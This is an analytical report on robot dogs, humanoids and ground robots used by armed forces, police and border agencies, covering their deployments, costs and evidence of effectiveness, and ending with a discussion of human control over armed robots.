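Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida began work on robot dogs in July 2020. In March 2021, Air Force teams gave the base's security squadron four prototype Vision 60s, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hanscom teams support testing of A.I. and 'robotic dogs' at Tyndall*. The base said the robots were to patrol remote areas while guards watched more critical ones.

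Each robot follows a set path while a member of the security forces watches, according to Task & Purpose's *Robot dogs are coming to an Air Force base near you*. A person can also take over. In ASIS International's *Robot Dogs Set to Augment U.S. Air Force Base Security*, Major Jordan Criss, the squadron's commander, said operators would drive the robots from the base's operations centre with a virtual-reality headset.

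Dyess Air Force Base in Texas became the second base to use them, two years after Tyndall. Criss said there that the robots would not replace real working dogs, according to AviationPros' *Hi-Tech Working 'Dogs' Make Robotic Paw Prints While Patrolling Air Force Base*. The Air Force has said much more about the robots' sensors than about how many intruders they have found or how often they break down. Their adoption at a second base suggests that staff at Tyndall were reasonably satisfied, but two bases in two years is slow growth.

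The Air Force has since begun using them to inspect aircraft. The Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex in Georgia repairs large aircraft such as the C-130 transport. In August 2026 it was testing a system from the security company Asylon that scans aircraft for damage with a robot dog and a drone, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Pairs Robot Dogs, Drones For Aircraft Inspections*. By December the base was adopting the drones and the robot dog, a Spot, to shorten the intake process for aircraft that need repair, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes*.

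The Air Force is also buying humanoids for the same depot. Digit, Agility Robotics' warehouse robot, will soon help with aircraft inspections there, according to South (2026), in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections*. An aircraft depot is much like a factory, with level floors and mains power, and an airline could use the same machines for the same job. So this purchase has little to do with the argument that armed forces will buy first because their people are in danger.

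### Bombs, chemicals and radiation

Soldiers have used robots, mostly tracked ones, against bombs for more than 20 years, and legged robots are only starting to compete. According to AviationPros, the Vision 60 can carry an arm or a disruptor, a device that breaks a bomb apart before it can explode. In combat, legged robots have so far mostly searched for explosives, which other machines or people then dealt with.

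A 51 kg robot dog can find a trap in a doorway, but clearing explosives from whole streets takes heavier machines. Before entering Gaza City in September 2025, the Israeli army sent uncrewed armoured personnel carriers to clear booby-trapped streets and buildings, according to JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive*. Israel's Army Radio described the scale as "industrial".

Chemical and radiation checks are a more natural job for a small legged robot, because it only has to carry a sensor to the right place. A soldier doing the same job needs a protective suit, which is hot and slow to work in. AviationPros reports that the Vision 60 can carry sensors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear contamination. In *Rise of the AI soldiers* (The Independent, Uganda, 2026, reprinted from Time), Foundation co-founder Mike LeBlanc argues that robots are immune to all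 these hazards. That is roughly true of doses that would harm a person, although strong radiation also damages electronics. So far, the evidence is only a list of sensors the robot can carry, which is much weaker than a record of missions.

### Tunnels and buildings in Gaza

The war in Gaza gave Israeli troops a strong reason to send machines into tunnels ahead of them. In early November 2023 a booby-trapped tunnel entrance killed five soldiers, and Hamas had built explosives into the walls of some tunnels, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Israeli engineers searched tunnels with drones and underground robots. They rarely sent dogs with cameras on their backs, because the traps could kill the dogs. *The Dogs of Urban War*, also from the Modern War Institute, reports that the Israeli army's dog unit, Oketz, lost three soldiers and 42 dogs in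 the war.

At first the Israeli army left tunnels mainly to Yahalom, a specialist engineering unit. The U.S. Army's *Subterranean Operations* describes how this had to change because the tunnel network was so large. Many more units then needed a way to look underground.

Brothers in Arms, an organisation of Israeli reservists, bought three Vision 60 robots and donated them to the army, according to Globes' *Israel recruits robot dogs for Gaza fighting*. At the robot's more recent price, the three would cost about $500,000. The donation shows that people who knew the fighting thought the robot was worth having, but not that the defence ministry wanted a fleet.

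Israeli forces used the robots in tunnels to find traps and enemy positions, according to The New Arab's *'Robodogs' part of Israel's 'army of robots' in Gaza war*. The robots were mainly used to take a first look at buildings, open ground and tunnels in place of soldiers and dogs from the Oketz unit, according to a Haaretz article reposted by JFJFP as *Gaza becomes Israel's testing ground for military robots*. Some carried the Rooster, a smaller robot that can fly, on their backs.

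The same article reports that a number of the robot dogs were damaged or destroyed. An army may well count that as a success if each one went where a soldier or dog would have gone. The robots' use in Gaza shows that the job suits a quadruped, but we can't tell how reliably quadrupeds do it without knowing the size of the fleet and the number of missions.

Israeli officials have given much larger figures, but not for legged robots. Yaron Sarig, who heads the defence ministry's AI and autonomy programme, said that Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems" in the war, including drone swarms (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Jerusalem Post reported his claim that robotic systems had covered thousands of kilometres in the invasion. Schweiger (2025) reports in *'When our robot takes a bullet, it saves a soldier's life'* that small robots made by the Israeli company Roboteam were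 used extensively in the tunnels, but Roboteam is best known for tracked robots, not legged ones.

### Robot dogs in Ukraine

Ukraine tried much cheaper quadrupeds. At a demonstration in August 2024, a robot dog called BAD One stood, crouched, ran and jumped on its operator's commands (Fortune, *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line*, 2024). Its makers wanted it to inspect Russian trenches and buildings with a thermal camera and to detect mines. They said its low height would make it hard to spot.

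In the same month, infantry of Ukraine's 28th Mechanized Brigade posted footage of a remote-controlled quadruped they were testing for reconnaissance at Toretsk, in the east. Janes noted that it closely resembled Unitree's Go2 and that a soldier could carry it in one hand. Ukraine's Ground Forces said the robot was doing combat tasks, and one unit commander said every unit should have one, according to Kyiv Post.

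Kyiv Post also reports that Ukraine received more than 30 robot dogs from Britain, at about $9,000 each. Thirty would cost about $270,000, less than two Vision 60s. A unit can afford to lose robots at that price, which matters more at the front than at an air base.

The evidence for how well they worked is poor. Janes described the Toretsk footage as promotional in style, and a demonstration for journalists doesn't show how the robots perform in combat. The best later evidence is a remark in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*, which lists four-legged machines with wheeled and tracked ones as ground robots that succeed on the battlefield. Ukraine's published mission totals don't separate the three types. About thirty robot dogs would be a very small part of a ground robot fleet that now numbers in the tens of thousands.

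### Ukraine's supply robots

Russian drones have made it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near the front. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes burnt-out cars along the roads of the Kharkiv region. Soldiers there still need food, water and ammunition, and the wounded need to be evacuated. Ukraine has therefore turned to remotely driven vehicles, and almost every brigade now has a company or battalion that runs them, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026).

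Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots from January to November 2026. The October figure in the table comes from Farrell, and the other figures come from *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

| Month in 2026 | Missions | Missions per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
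| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

US robots went on about 30,000 missions in Iraq in 2006. Ukraine's robots now go on more than that in a month, although driving a load to a trench is simpler than examining a roadside bomb.

These figures are more reliable than most wartime claims, because units record each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at the state defence-technology agency Brave1 then check the record. But units earn points for missions that they can spend on equipment, so they have good reason to record every trip. Farrell reports that units log successful missions, so a robot that hit a mine halfway would not appear in the total. The count therefore measures how much the robots do, but not how often they fail.

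Most of the work is carrying supplies. Units of Ukraine's National Guard used robots to deliver nearly 6,200 tonnes and evacuate 499 soldiers, according to the Ukrainian news summary *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (h.ua, 2026). If the average load was 200 kg, which is a guess, that is about 31,000 supply runs, or roughly 60 for each soldier evacuated. Evacuation is probably rarer because it is harder. Somebody usually has to lift the wounded soldier onto the robot, and the soldier is then exposed to drones on a slow vehicle. The Guard's robots also laid 143,000 mines and other obstacles.

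Some units now depend on these robots. A battalion commander in the Third Army Corps said they handled about 80% of the corps's frontline supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). That is one officer's estimate for a corps known for using robots, so it is probably well above the average. The Insider reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026.

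President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered Ukraine's military to field at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026. Brave1's head of ground robots expected contracts for 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Milwaukee Independent (2026). These planned orders, for wheeled and tracked robots, exceeded the roughly 22,000 humanoids that makers shipped worldwide in the same six months.

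### Driving and losing them

A person usually steers each robot by radio, and the radio link is the weak point. Trees, buildings and dips in the ground block the signal to a ground robot much more than to a drone in the air, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said in May 2026. Crews use backup radios and relays in the air to keep the link, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Wheeled robots also struggle on soft ground. In November 2026 a photographer near Kramatorsk photographed soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand.

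One way around the radio problem is to let the robot drive itself along a known route. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that a unit of Ukraine's 2nd Shostka Regiment scanned a route with a laser, built a 3D map and had a robot drive itself almost 20 km. The crew could then watch for mines and Russian drones instead of steering. A robot dog's recorded patrol at an air base is similar, but the Ukrainian robot drove about twice as far as a Vision 60 can walk on one charge. A shell crater that appeared after the scan would presumably still need a person's attention.

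Both sides lose many robots. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The 2026 figure, which covers less than a year, may be higher because it includes robots that were damaged and later repaired, or because two units claimed the same robot. Even the lower figure is about three times the number of robots Ghost Robotics has ever shipped.

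Heavy losses favour cheap machines that carry a lot. Euromaidan Press reports that by mid-2026 Ukrainian units had received 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million through one of the state's online marketplaces. The average price was about $11,400. The table compares a robot at that price with two legged robots, assuming each makes 20 trips before the enemy destroys it. The 200 kg load is the same guess as before. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the Phantom's price as $150,000, half what Foundation charges the US government.

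| Robot | Price | Load | Cost per trip | Cost per kg delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Ukrainian ground robot | $11,400 | 200 kg | $570 | $2.85 |
| Phantom MK-1 humanoid | $150,000 | 20 kg | $7,500 | $375 |
| Vision 60 quadruped | $165,000 | 10 kg | $8,250 | $825 |

The Phantom would have to survive about 130 times as many trips as the wheeled or tracked robot to match its cost per kilogram. The comparison is unfair to the Vision 60, which was not designed to haul supplies, and it leaves out places that only legs can reach. But armies can also alter some of those places to suit wheels and tracks. The Lowy Institute quotes a prediction that Ukraine will have to dig wider and smoother trenches for wheeled and tracked robots. An army willing to do that needs fewer robots that can walk.

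### The two Phantoms

Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026, "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support", according to Time. Militarnyi says CNBC later reported that they had mainly done supply work in dangerous areas. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* gives a third version, in which Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says that the testing in Ukraine included weapons, while the American trial was limited to handling them without firing.

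The purpose may have changed after the robots arrived, or Foundation may have mixed its plans with what the robots did. The supply account is the most believable because it was given after the trial and includes the trial's disappointments. The weapons account is the least believable because it is hard to tell whether it describes what the robots did or what Foundation hopes they will do.

Nearly everything known about the results comes from Pathak and LeBlanc. Pathak says that the US government supported the tests, that Ukrainian officials took part and that the robots showed potential for supply work. Foundation called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. Euromaidan Press also calls the Phantom the only humanoid tested in real combat conditions in Ukraine, though that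 claim may come from the company. It is still unclear how close the robots came to the front, how far they walked and how often they fell. Foundation could answer these questions, but an assessment from the Ukrainian soldiers who worked with the robots would be more valuable.

Foundation's admissions about the robot's faults are easier to trust than its claims of success, because it had no reason to invent faults. The MK-1 had a small payload, poor protection against damp, and too little battery life for large-scale use. It was also unsteady. A Phantom collapsed more than once indoors during Time's visit to Foundation's headquarters.

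LeBlanc came back from Ukraine more convinced that humanoids have a place there. Troops live in bunkers and come under drone attack whenever they go outside, and a humanoid could bring them supplies or look into low bunkers that drones can't enter. LeBlanc also thinks a robot with a human-like heat signature might confuse enemy surveillance, but that could just as easily be a drawback, because Russian drone pilots look for that signature. The bunker argument is better, but a small quadruped could get into most of the same places, and one of the British robot dogs costs about a seventeenth as much as a Phantom.

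Foundation planned to send an improved model to Ukraine in 2026. Time reported in March that the MK-2 was due in April, but the company did not unveil it until November.

Ukraine is now funding its own humanoids on a small scale. Brave1 has opened a grant competition for two-legged military robots, and its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, cited the speed of development in China and the United States as the reason. Developers can start with simple machines and improve them. Humanoids share a planned fund of more than 100 million hryvnias (about $2.4 million) with aerial buggies, laser air defence and other technologies, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. In the first half of 2026 the ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot for military use, none of them two-legged.

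### Taking ground

Wheeled and tracked robots have started to attack positions as well as supply them. In late 2025 a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days without any soldiers there, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so either people had to go to it or it had to return to them. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry and that the Russians there had surrendered, according to The National (2026).

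In a larger attempt, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines with no soldiers among them, but Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe expects the failure to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later wave may get through. That is possible, but the defender's drones are also cheap, and an attacker who loses 28 robots at a time needs a reason to expect the next wave to do better.

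Legs should matter more for clearing buildings than for these other uses, because stairs, doors and furniture stop most wheeled robots. The most detailed plan for this comes from China. In August 2025, researchers at a National University of Defense Technology test centre in Xi'an published a study of an urban assault force, which Baptista described for Reuters. In the study, six combat robots, split between two assault teams, work with ground troops to clear an enemy-held building floor by floor and room by room.

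The six could be humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles, so the plan does not depend on humanoids. The researchers modelled equipment they thought could be available within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Colby Adcock, who runs the American military AI company Scout AI and sits on the board of the humanoid maker Figure AI, told Time that combat humanoids were probably "a couple years out". Adcock's commercial interest in military AI may partly explain this optimism.

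The study left out much of what makes a building hard to clear. It did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules of engagement (the instructions on when troops may fire) or how they would deal with civilians. Soldiers entering a room may have a second or two to decide whether the person in front of them is a fighter, a hostage or a child. Because the model has no civilians, it can show how six robots might divide up the rooms, but not whether they should be sent in.

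Reuters found no evidence that any Chinese military unit has an armed humanoid, but Chinese military media already show humanoids in combat. In December 2025 the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan, released an AI-generated video of humanoids and quadrupeds overwhelming the island's defences.

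## What police use them for

American police already use robot dogs to search buildings for people who may be armed, a smaller version of the job in the Chinese study. They normally send one unarmed robot, and an officer steers it throughout. They do this rarely. Los Angeles used its robot dog four times in the year to June 2025. Police also send robot dogs towards suspected bombs and chemical spills. They seldom use them for patrols, the main military job, and New York's police force forbids such patrols.

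### An armed man in a basement

One of the best-documented call-outs took place in Barnstable, Massachusetts, on 6 March 2024. Police accused a 30-year-old man of holding his mother at knifepoint. They got her and other relatives out of the house, leaving him barricaded inside, according to The Washington Times (2024). He had also fired at officers with a rifle. Three members of the State Police bomb squad joined the local tactical team at the house at noon, bringing two tracked PackBots and a Spot they called Roscoe.

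Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024) describes the rest of the incident. Trooper John Ragosa steered Spot through the two upper floors and found nobody. He then took it down to the basement, checked a closet and was about to open another door when the man came out of a bedroom with the rifle. The man knocked the robot over and started up the stairs. Spot can right itself after a fall, so Ragosa got it back on its feet and followed the man up the stairs with it. The man knocked it down again and raised the rifle, and Ragosa lost the connection. The troopers later found that the man had shot the robot three times.

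The man also fired at one of the PackBots, which was outside a sliding door, but missed and hit a swimming pool. Officers then put tear gas into the house, and he surrendered soon after. Boston Dynamics said it was the first time anyone had shot a Spot, according to Newsday.

Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, calls this a hostage rescue in which police used Spot to corner the man. But in the other accounts, his mother was already out, and Ragosa was using the robot to find him.

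Senior officers usually decide whether to send a robot. In Los Angeles, both the commander at the scene and the head of the counter-terrorism bureau (or a deputy) must approve. In New York, a supervisor from one of two specialist units decides. Police there do not ask a court first because they use these robots only in emergencies, according to the NYPD policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026).

The operator stays at the scene and steers the robot with a tablet and joysticks. The tablet shows live video from several cameras, including a thermal camera that picks up body heat in the dark. Other officers can watch the video on larger screens. In New York the operator can also hear sounds around the robot and speak through it, so police can negotiate with someone without standing at the door. The New York force does not record the video or sound.

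### Bombs, chemicals and a collapsed garage

Police have also sent Spot to other emergencies. In 2022, police in St. Petersburg, Florida, used it to check whether a man was armed after he crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son. In 2024, the Massachusetts squad used one to assess a chemical waste accident at a school. Seattle's bomb squad can use Spot's arm to open a door, pick up a suspected bomb and put it in a safe container while the operator is nearly a mile away, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026).

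Police also have drones and tracked robots for this work. Ragosa told Kelly that Spot can often go where drones can't, and that its battery lasts at least three times as long. Seattle already had five tracked robots, which are heavier than Spot and harder to manoeuvre on stairs. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, says the question for police forces is whether the extra mobility is worth the cost and complexity.

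### How many forces have one, and who pays

More than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot in November 2025, according to figures Boston Dynamics gave Kelly. The company says the United States has 466 bomb squads, so even if all of those teams were American bomb squads, only about one American squad in eight would have a Spot. The count leaves out other makers' quadrupeds.

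Boston Dynamics also told Kelly that most of its customers are still industrial. About 2,000 Spots were in operation worldwide, so the 60 teams would have 3% to 6% of them if each had one or two. Italy's national police also use Spot. Dubai's police showed a prototype robot dog in 2018 but were still researching the technology in 2024 because the robots could not match real police dogs, according to the University of Michigan policy memo *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* (Pusic and Garon, 2024).

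Police pay well above the base price, which was about $100,000 in 2025, because they add arms, cameras and other equipment.

| Police force | Robots | Price | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts State Police, 2020 and 2022 | 2 | About $250,000 each | Mainly state grants |
| New York, 2023 | 2 | $750,000 for both | Seized assets |
| Los Angeles, 2023 | 1 | $278,000 | Private donation |
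| Seattle, 2026 | 1 | $360,000 | Federal emergency management grant |

Portland's police bought their bomb squad a Spot for $150,000, Landes reported in *Portland Police Add Robot Dog to Bomb Squad Arsenal*.

None of the forces in the table paid mainly from a city's ordinary budget, so their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than they look. A police chief who spends a grant or a gift on a robot doesn't have to give up officers or patrol cars, and might not have bought it otherwise. The city still has to pay for repairs and training. A Los Angeles resident warned the city council before it accepted the donation that the robot would cost the public far more over time, according to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'*.

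### New York's robot dog

New York's police department acquired its first Spot, which it called Digidog, in December 2020 under a contract worth about $94,000. It used the robot on about six missions, according to TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026). In one, officers used it for reconnaissance after a gunman barricaded himself in a basement. In another, they sent it into a house ahead of them to investigate a reported home invasion.

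Footage of the robot caused a backlash over surveillance and over the cost at a time when the city's budget was tight, and the department ended the contract in April 2021. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, complained that opponents had found language "to somehow make this evil", according to Fortune (2021). A spokesperson for Mayor Bill de Blasio said he was "glad the Digidog was put down".

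The next mayor, Eric Adams, a former police officer, brought the robot back. "Digidog is out of the pound", he announced in April 2023, according to StateScoop. The department bought two for $750,000, including some supporting technology, according to Pusic and Garon. The money came from a federal programme that gives local police a share of the proceeds from property forfeited in criminal investigations, as NCJA explains. Using this money largely answered the objection about the city's budget, but not the one about surveillance.

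The following week, the robot was used at a collapsed parking garage. Adams said that without it "we would have placed those firefighters in jeopardy", according to Amsterdam News (2023). The collapse was a better reason to use a legged robot than most armed standoffs are, because tracked robots struggle on rubble and a damaged building can fall on rescuers.

A city watchdog criticised the department for not writing a separate policy for the robot when it returned, according to City & State (2024). The department published one in February 2026. Officers log the date, place, purpose and operator of each use, but the policy doesn't give the total number of uses for the two robots.

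### Los Angeles and its log

The Los Angeles Police Foundation offered to donate a Spot, and in May 2023 the city council voted 8 to 4 to accept it. The police had to report on its use every quarter at first, and have had to report twice a year since September 2024. They agreed to use it only in certain emergencies, which LAPD's *“QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2023) lists as active shooters, hostage situations, barricaded suspects, explosives, hazardous materials, natural disasters, and search and rescue.

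Los Angeles police used their robot dog four times in its first year, according to Audacy's *When is the LAPD robot dog deployed?*. Two of those uses were between October and December 2023. In one, officers watched a man they suspected of firing into a neighbour's apartment. In the other, they tried to contain a gun while negotiating with a man on a bus, NBC Los Angeles reported.

The next full set of records, in LAPD's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025.

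| Date | Situation | What happened with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Search for more suspects after a police shooting | Opened a door and checked several rooms, then had a camera fault and could not open another door. A police dog team finished the search and found nobody |
| 21 December 2024 | Man wanted for an assault with a sword | Scanned a pile of belongings in a neighbour's closet, where the thermal camera showed possible body heat. The man came out and police arrested him |
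| 11 February 2025 | Armed man in a shed | Searched around the shed. The man came out with a pistol, the operator kept him in view until he ran off, and police caught him later |
| 27 March 2025 | Man with a rifle in an apartment | Checked the route through the building after a police shooting and the man's arrest |

In all four cases, the police said that plants, debris or rough ground would have stopped a tracked robot, and at the shed they said branches would also have obstructed a drone. This supports the case for legs, but the reasons came from the officers who wanted to use the robot. The robot handled only a small part of the force's remote work. The force had used unarmed drones and ground robots 39 times in 2022, before the legged robot arrived.

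The buying rule used earlier for bomb squads gives a rough idea of whether four uses a year are enough to justify buying the robot. Under the same assumptions, a $278,000 robot that lasts six years costs about $46,000 a year, plus about $56,000 a year for upkeep at 20% of the price, or roughly $25,000 per use. At $10 million for each death prevented, the robot would be worth buying if an officer going in its place would have had more than about a 1 in 390 chance of being killed. Because the city got the robot free, it pays only for upkeep, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 720.

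An armed man coming out of a shed might well pose that much danger, but an apartment whose occupant is already under arrest probably does not. The calculation also leaves out the lives of suspects and bystanders, which could count strongly in the robot's favour if using the robot prevents a police shooting.

### Immigration and border agencies

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) recently spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor that can do similar work to Spot and also release smoke. *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) reported that on 27 August 2026 the agency announced plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spots for inspecting dangerous or confined places. ICE did not intend to invite competing bids. The money would buy 10 to 20 Spots at the base price, but no more than five at the price Seattle paid.

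By 29 September ICE had a contract to use Spot in hazardous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border, according to *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026). If this was the purchase described in the public notice, the contract followed about a month later, much faster than the Pentagon's budget process. ICE planned to use a simplified procedure for commercial products, which made a robot that factories already buy easier to purchase than one that needs development.

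The purchase does not show that ICE uses robot dogs routinely. The notice listed Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance, without explanation. A senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said the agency would not use the robots to arrest people. Other federal agencies, including the Secret Service, already have the same technology, according to WSB-TV's *ICE plans to spend $2 million on robot dogs* (2026).

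The department is also testing Cerberus, a Spot adapted with an arm, cameras and room for environmental sensors. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (October 2026) described a field trial in El Paso, Texas, where the department tested the robot alongside radios that form a network by relaying each other's signals. The network could help with weak reception inside buildings. The trial involved first responders and was not a border patrol.

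### Chinese police robots

According to Pusic and Garon, robot dogs patrolled streets and apartment corridors during Shanghai's Covid lockdown in spring 2022, playing instructions to stay inside and get tested. The robots were useful because they kept people away from a possible source of infection, but their use was an emergency measure. The city also used drones.

Some Chinese humanoids direct traffic, but such appearances do not show that police use them routinely. A humanoid at a junction with an officer next to it saves no labour, and a patrol that draws a crowd may be mainly publicity for the police or the maker. Repeat orders from police forces, regular working hours and fewer officers at the same post would be better evidence of routine use.

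In November 2025 UBTECH won an order worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) from a humanoid robotics centre in Fangchenggang, a city in Guangxi province near the Vietnamese border. The robots were to guide travellers, help manage crowds, patrol and move goods as part of a pilot project. ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, described the order as a contract to supply humanoids to border checkpoints, which can make a planned pilot sound like a deployment.

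KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract* describes the same order as equipment for a robot data collection and testing centre and an AI education project, and doesn't mention the border. Both descriptions can be true if the centre planned to lend some robots to the checkpoints. But the buyer was a centre that trains and tests robots, so the order belongs with the data collection purchases that make up much of the humanoid market, and it doesn't show that border police had decided to buy humanoids.

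UBTECH had already won a 126 million yuan order for another data collection and testing centre in the same province, according to TechNode (2025). Together the two orders were worth 390 million yuan, more than a third of the 1.1 billion yuan in Walker humanoid orders that UBTECH had won in 2025.

### Do they prevent injuries?

The argument for police robots is that they save lives. An officer who looks into a room through a robot's camera can't be shot by the person inside, and has less reason to shoot that person. Police can also wait longer before going in. In the shed case in Los Angeles, the armed man came out to a robot instead of an officer standing at the door.

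The evidence from police forces consists of individual cases, which can't show what would have happened without the robot. The Massachusetts State Police say that sending Spot into the house in Barnstable "may have prevented" an exchange of gunfire involving an officer or a police dog. But the officers could have surrounded the house and used tear gas first, without sending anyone in, and tear gas was what brought the man out. Spot did find him, which may have helped them decide where to put the gas.

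The Los Angeles reports are more useful because they cover every use in a period, including a fault and a search that found nobody. They still have no comparison group. In two of the four cases, police opened fire before sending in the robot, so it could not have prevented the shooting.

Pusic and Garon argue that bomb scares and hostage situations are too rare to justify buying expensive robots widely. Their rarity also makes the benefit hard to measure. Suppose that someone is hurt in 5% of armed standoffs after police arrive, and that a robot would halve this to 2.5%. The number of standoffs a study needs in each group is roughly

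n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the injury rates without and with a robot, and 7.84 is the standard factor for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The required sample is about 900 standoffs with a robot and 900 without. At four uses a year, Los Angeles would need 225 years to record the 900 with a robot. Sixty forces using robots at the same rate would need less than four years.

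Even a study of that size could be misleading. Police may send the robot to the most dangerous calls, which would make it look harmful, or to calm ones where they have time to set it up, which would make it look effective. Researchers would need to compare similar standoffs and count only injuries after a robot became available at the scene. New York and Los Angeles log each use, but a study would need equally good records of standoffs where police had no robot.

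## How robots carry and fire weapons

The robot dogs that American police send into buildings are normally unarmed. Armed forces have fitted similar machines with rifles, a rocket launcher and grenade launchers, but have shown them almost entirely at trade shows, on firing ranges and in exercises. Wheeled and tracked robots with machine guns are already in combat in Ukraine. Legs would let a robot carry a gun up stairs and into tunnels, but would make it a less steady base for firing. How much control a person has over the shooting depends on the software and the radio link, and hardly at all on whether the robot walks or rolls.

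### From sensor to shot

Before a gun fires, a person or a machine has to detect an object, identify it as a target, aim and authorise the shot. A soldier with a rifle does all of this in a moment, but on a robot the steps are separate, and engineers can assign each one to a person or to software.

In October 2021 the rifle maker SWORD Defense unveiled a remote-operated rifle for a Ghost Robotics quadruped (SWORD Defense, 2021). Ghost Robotics said an operator controlled the weapon entirely, according to TWZ's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*. By 2024 another American company, Onyx Industries, had supplied a gun system for Ghost Robotics quadrupeds called SENTRY, whose software automates more of the weapon's operation, according to Altman and Parken's *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* (2024).

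| Step | What it involves | Rifle shown in 2021 | SENTRY in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Noticing that something is there | Person | Software |
| Identifying | Working out what it is and whether it is an enemy | Person | Software picks out drones, people and vehicles, and a person judges the rest |
| Aiming | Pointing the gun and following the target | Person | Software locks on |
| Authorising | Deciding to shoot | Person | Person |
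| Firing | Releasing the shot | Remote command | Remote command |

Identifying enemies is the hardest step to automate. Recognising a person does not establish that the person is an enemy, and a farmer with a spade can look much like a soldier with a rifle. Whether someone is an enemy may depend on what they did a minute ago or on who lives in the house.

Aiming is much easier to automate, and armies already do it without robots. American forces have a limited number of computerised rifle sights that recognise targets and help soldiers hit them, according to TWZ's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested*.

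Automation has gone furthest in defence against drones. Sampson (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* that in July 2026 the Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, an autonomous gun, for its air defences. One reason for automation is that there is little time to respond. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and comes into view 200 metres away arrives in ten seconds. A drone is also easier to classify than a person, although it may belong to the gun's own side.

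### In the loop and on the loop

A gun with a *human in the loop* cannot fire until a person approves the attack, while a gun with a *human on the loop* can fire by itself as a person watches and can stop it. The second kind is an autonomous weapon system because it can select and attack targets without further human action. The SENTRY system keeps a person in the loop.

When the radio link is jammed, a gun that needs approval to fire stops working. This protects anyone it might have hit by mistake, but leaves troops without the covering fire they were counting on. A gun with a person on the loop can keep firing with nobody able to stop it, unless its makers have programmed it to stop when the link drops.

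Suppose a man steps out of a doorway and will be out of sight in ten seconds. The software takes a second to raise an alert, the video arrives half a second late, and the operator needs two seconds to look at the right part of the screen. Under both arrangements, that leaves the operator about six seconds to judge whether the man is a fighter and to act. If the operator does nothing, the robot does not fire under the first arrangement but may kill the man under the second.

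Giving one operator several robots uses up those seconds. If *n* robots each raise alerts at random at a rate of λ per second, and the operator needs *t* seconds for each, the chance that another robot raises an alert in the meantime is

P = 1 − e^(−(n − 1)λt)

If four robots each send an average of one alert a minute at random times, and an operator takes ten seconds to check each alert, the chance that another robot sends one during a check is 39%. With ten robots it is 78%. An operator who must approve every shot ("in the loop") would therefore miss targets and perhaps lose robots, while one who can only stop the robots from firing ("on the loop") would let them fire at people nobody had looked at.

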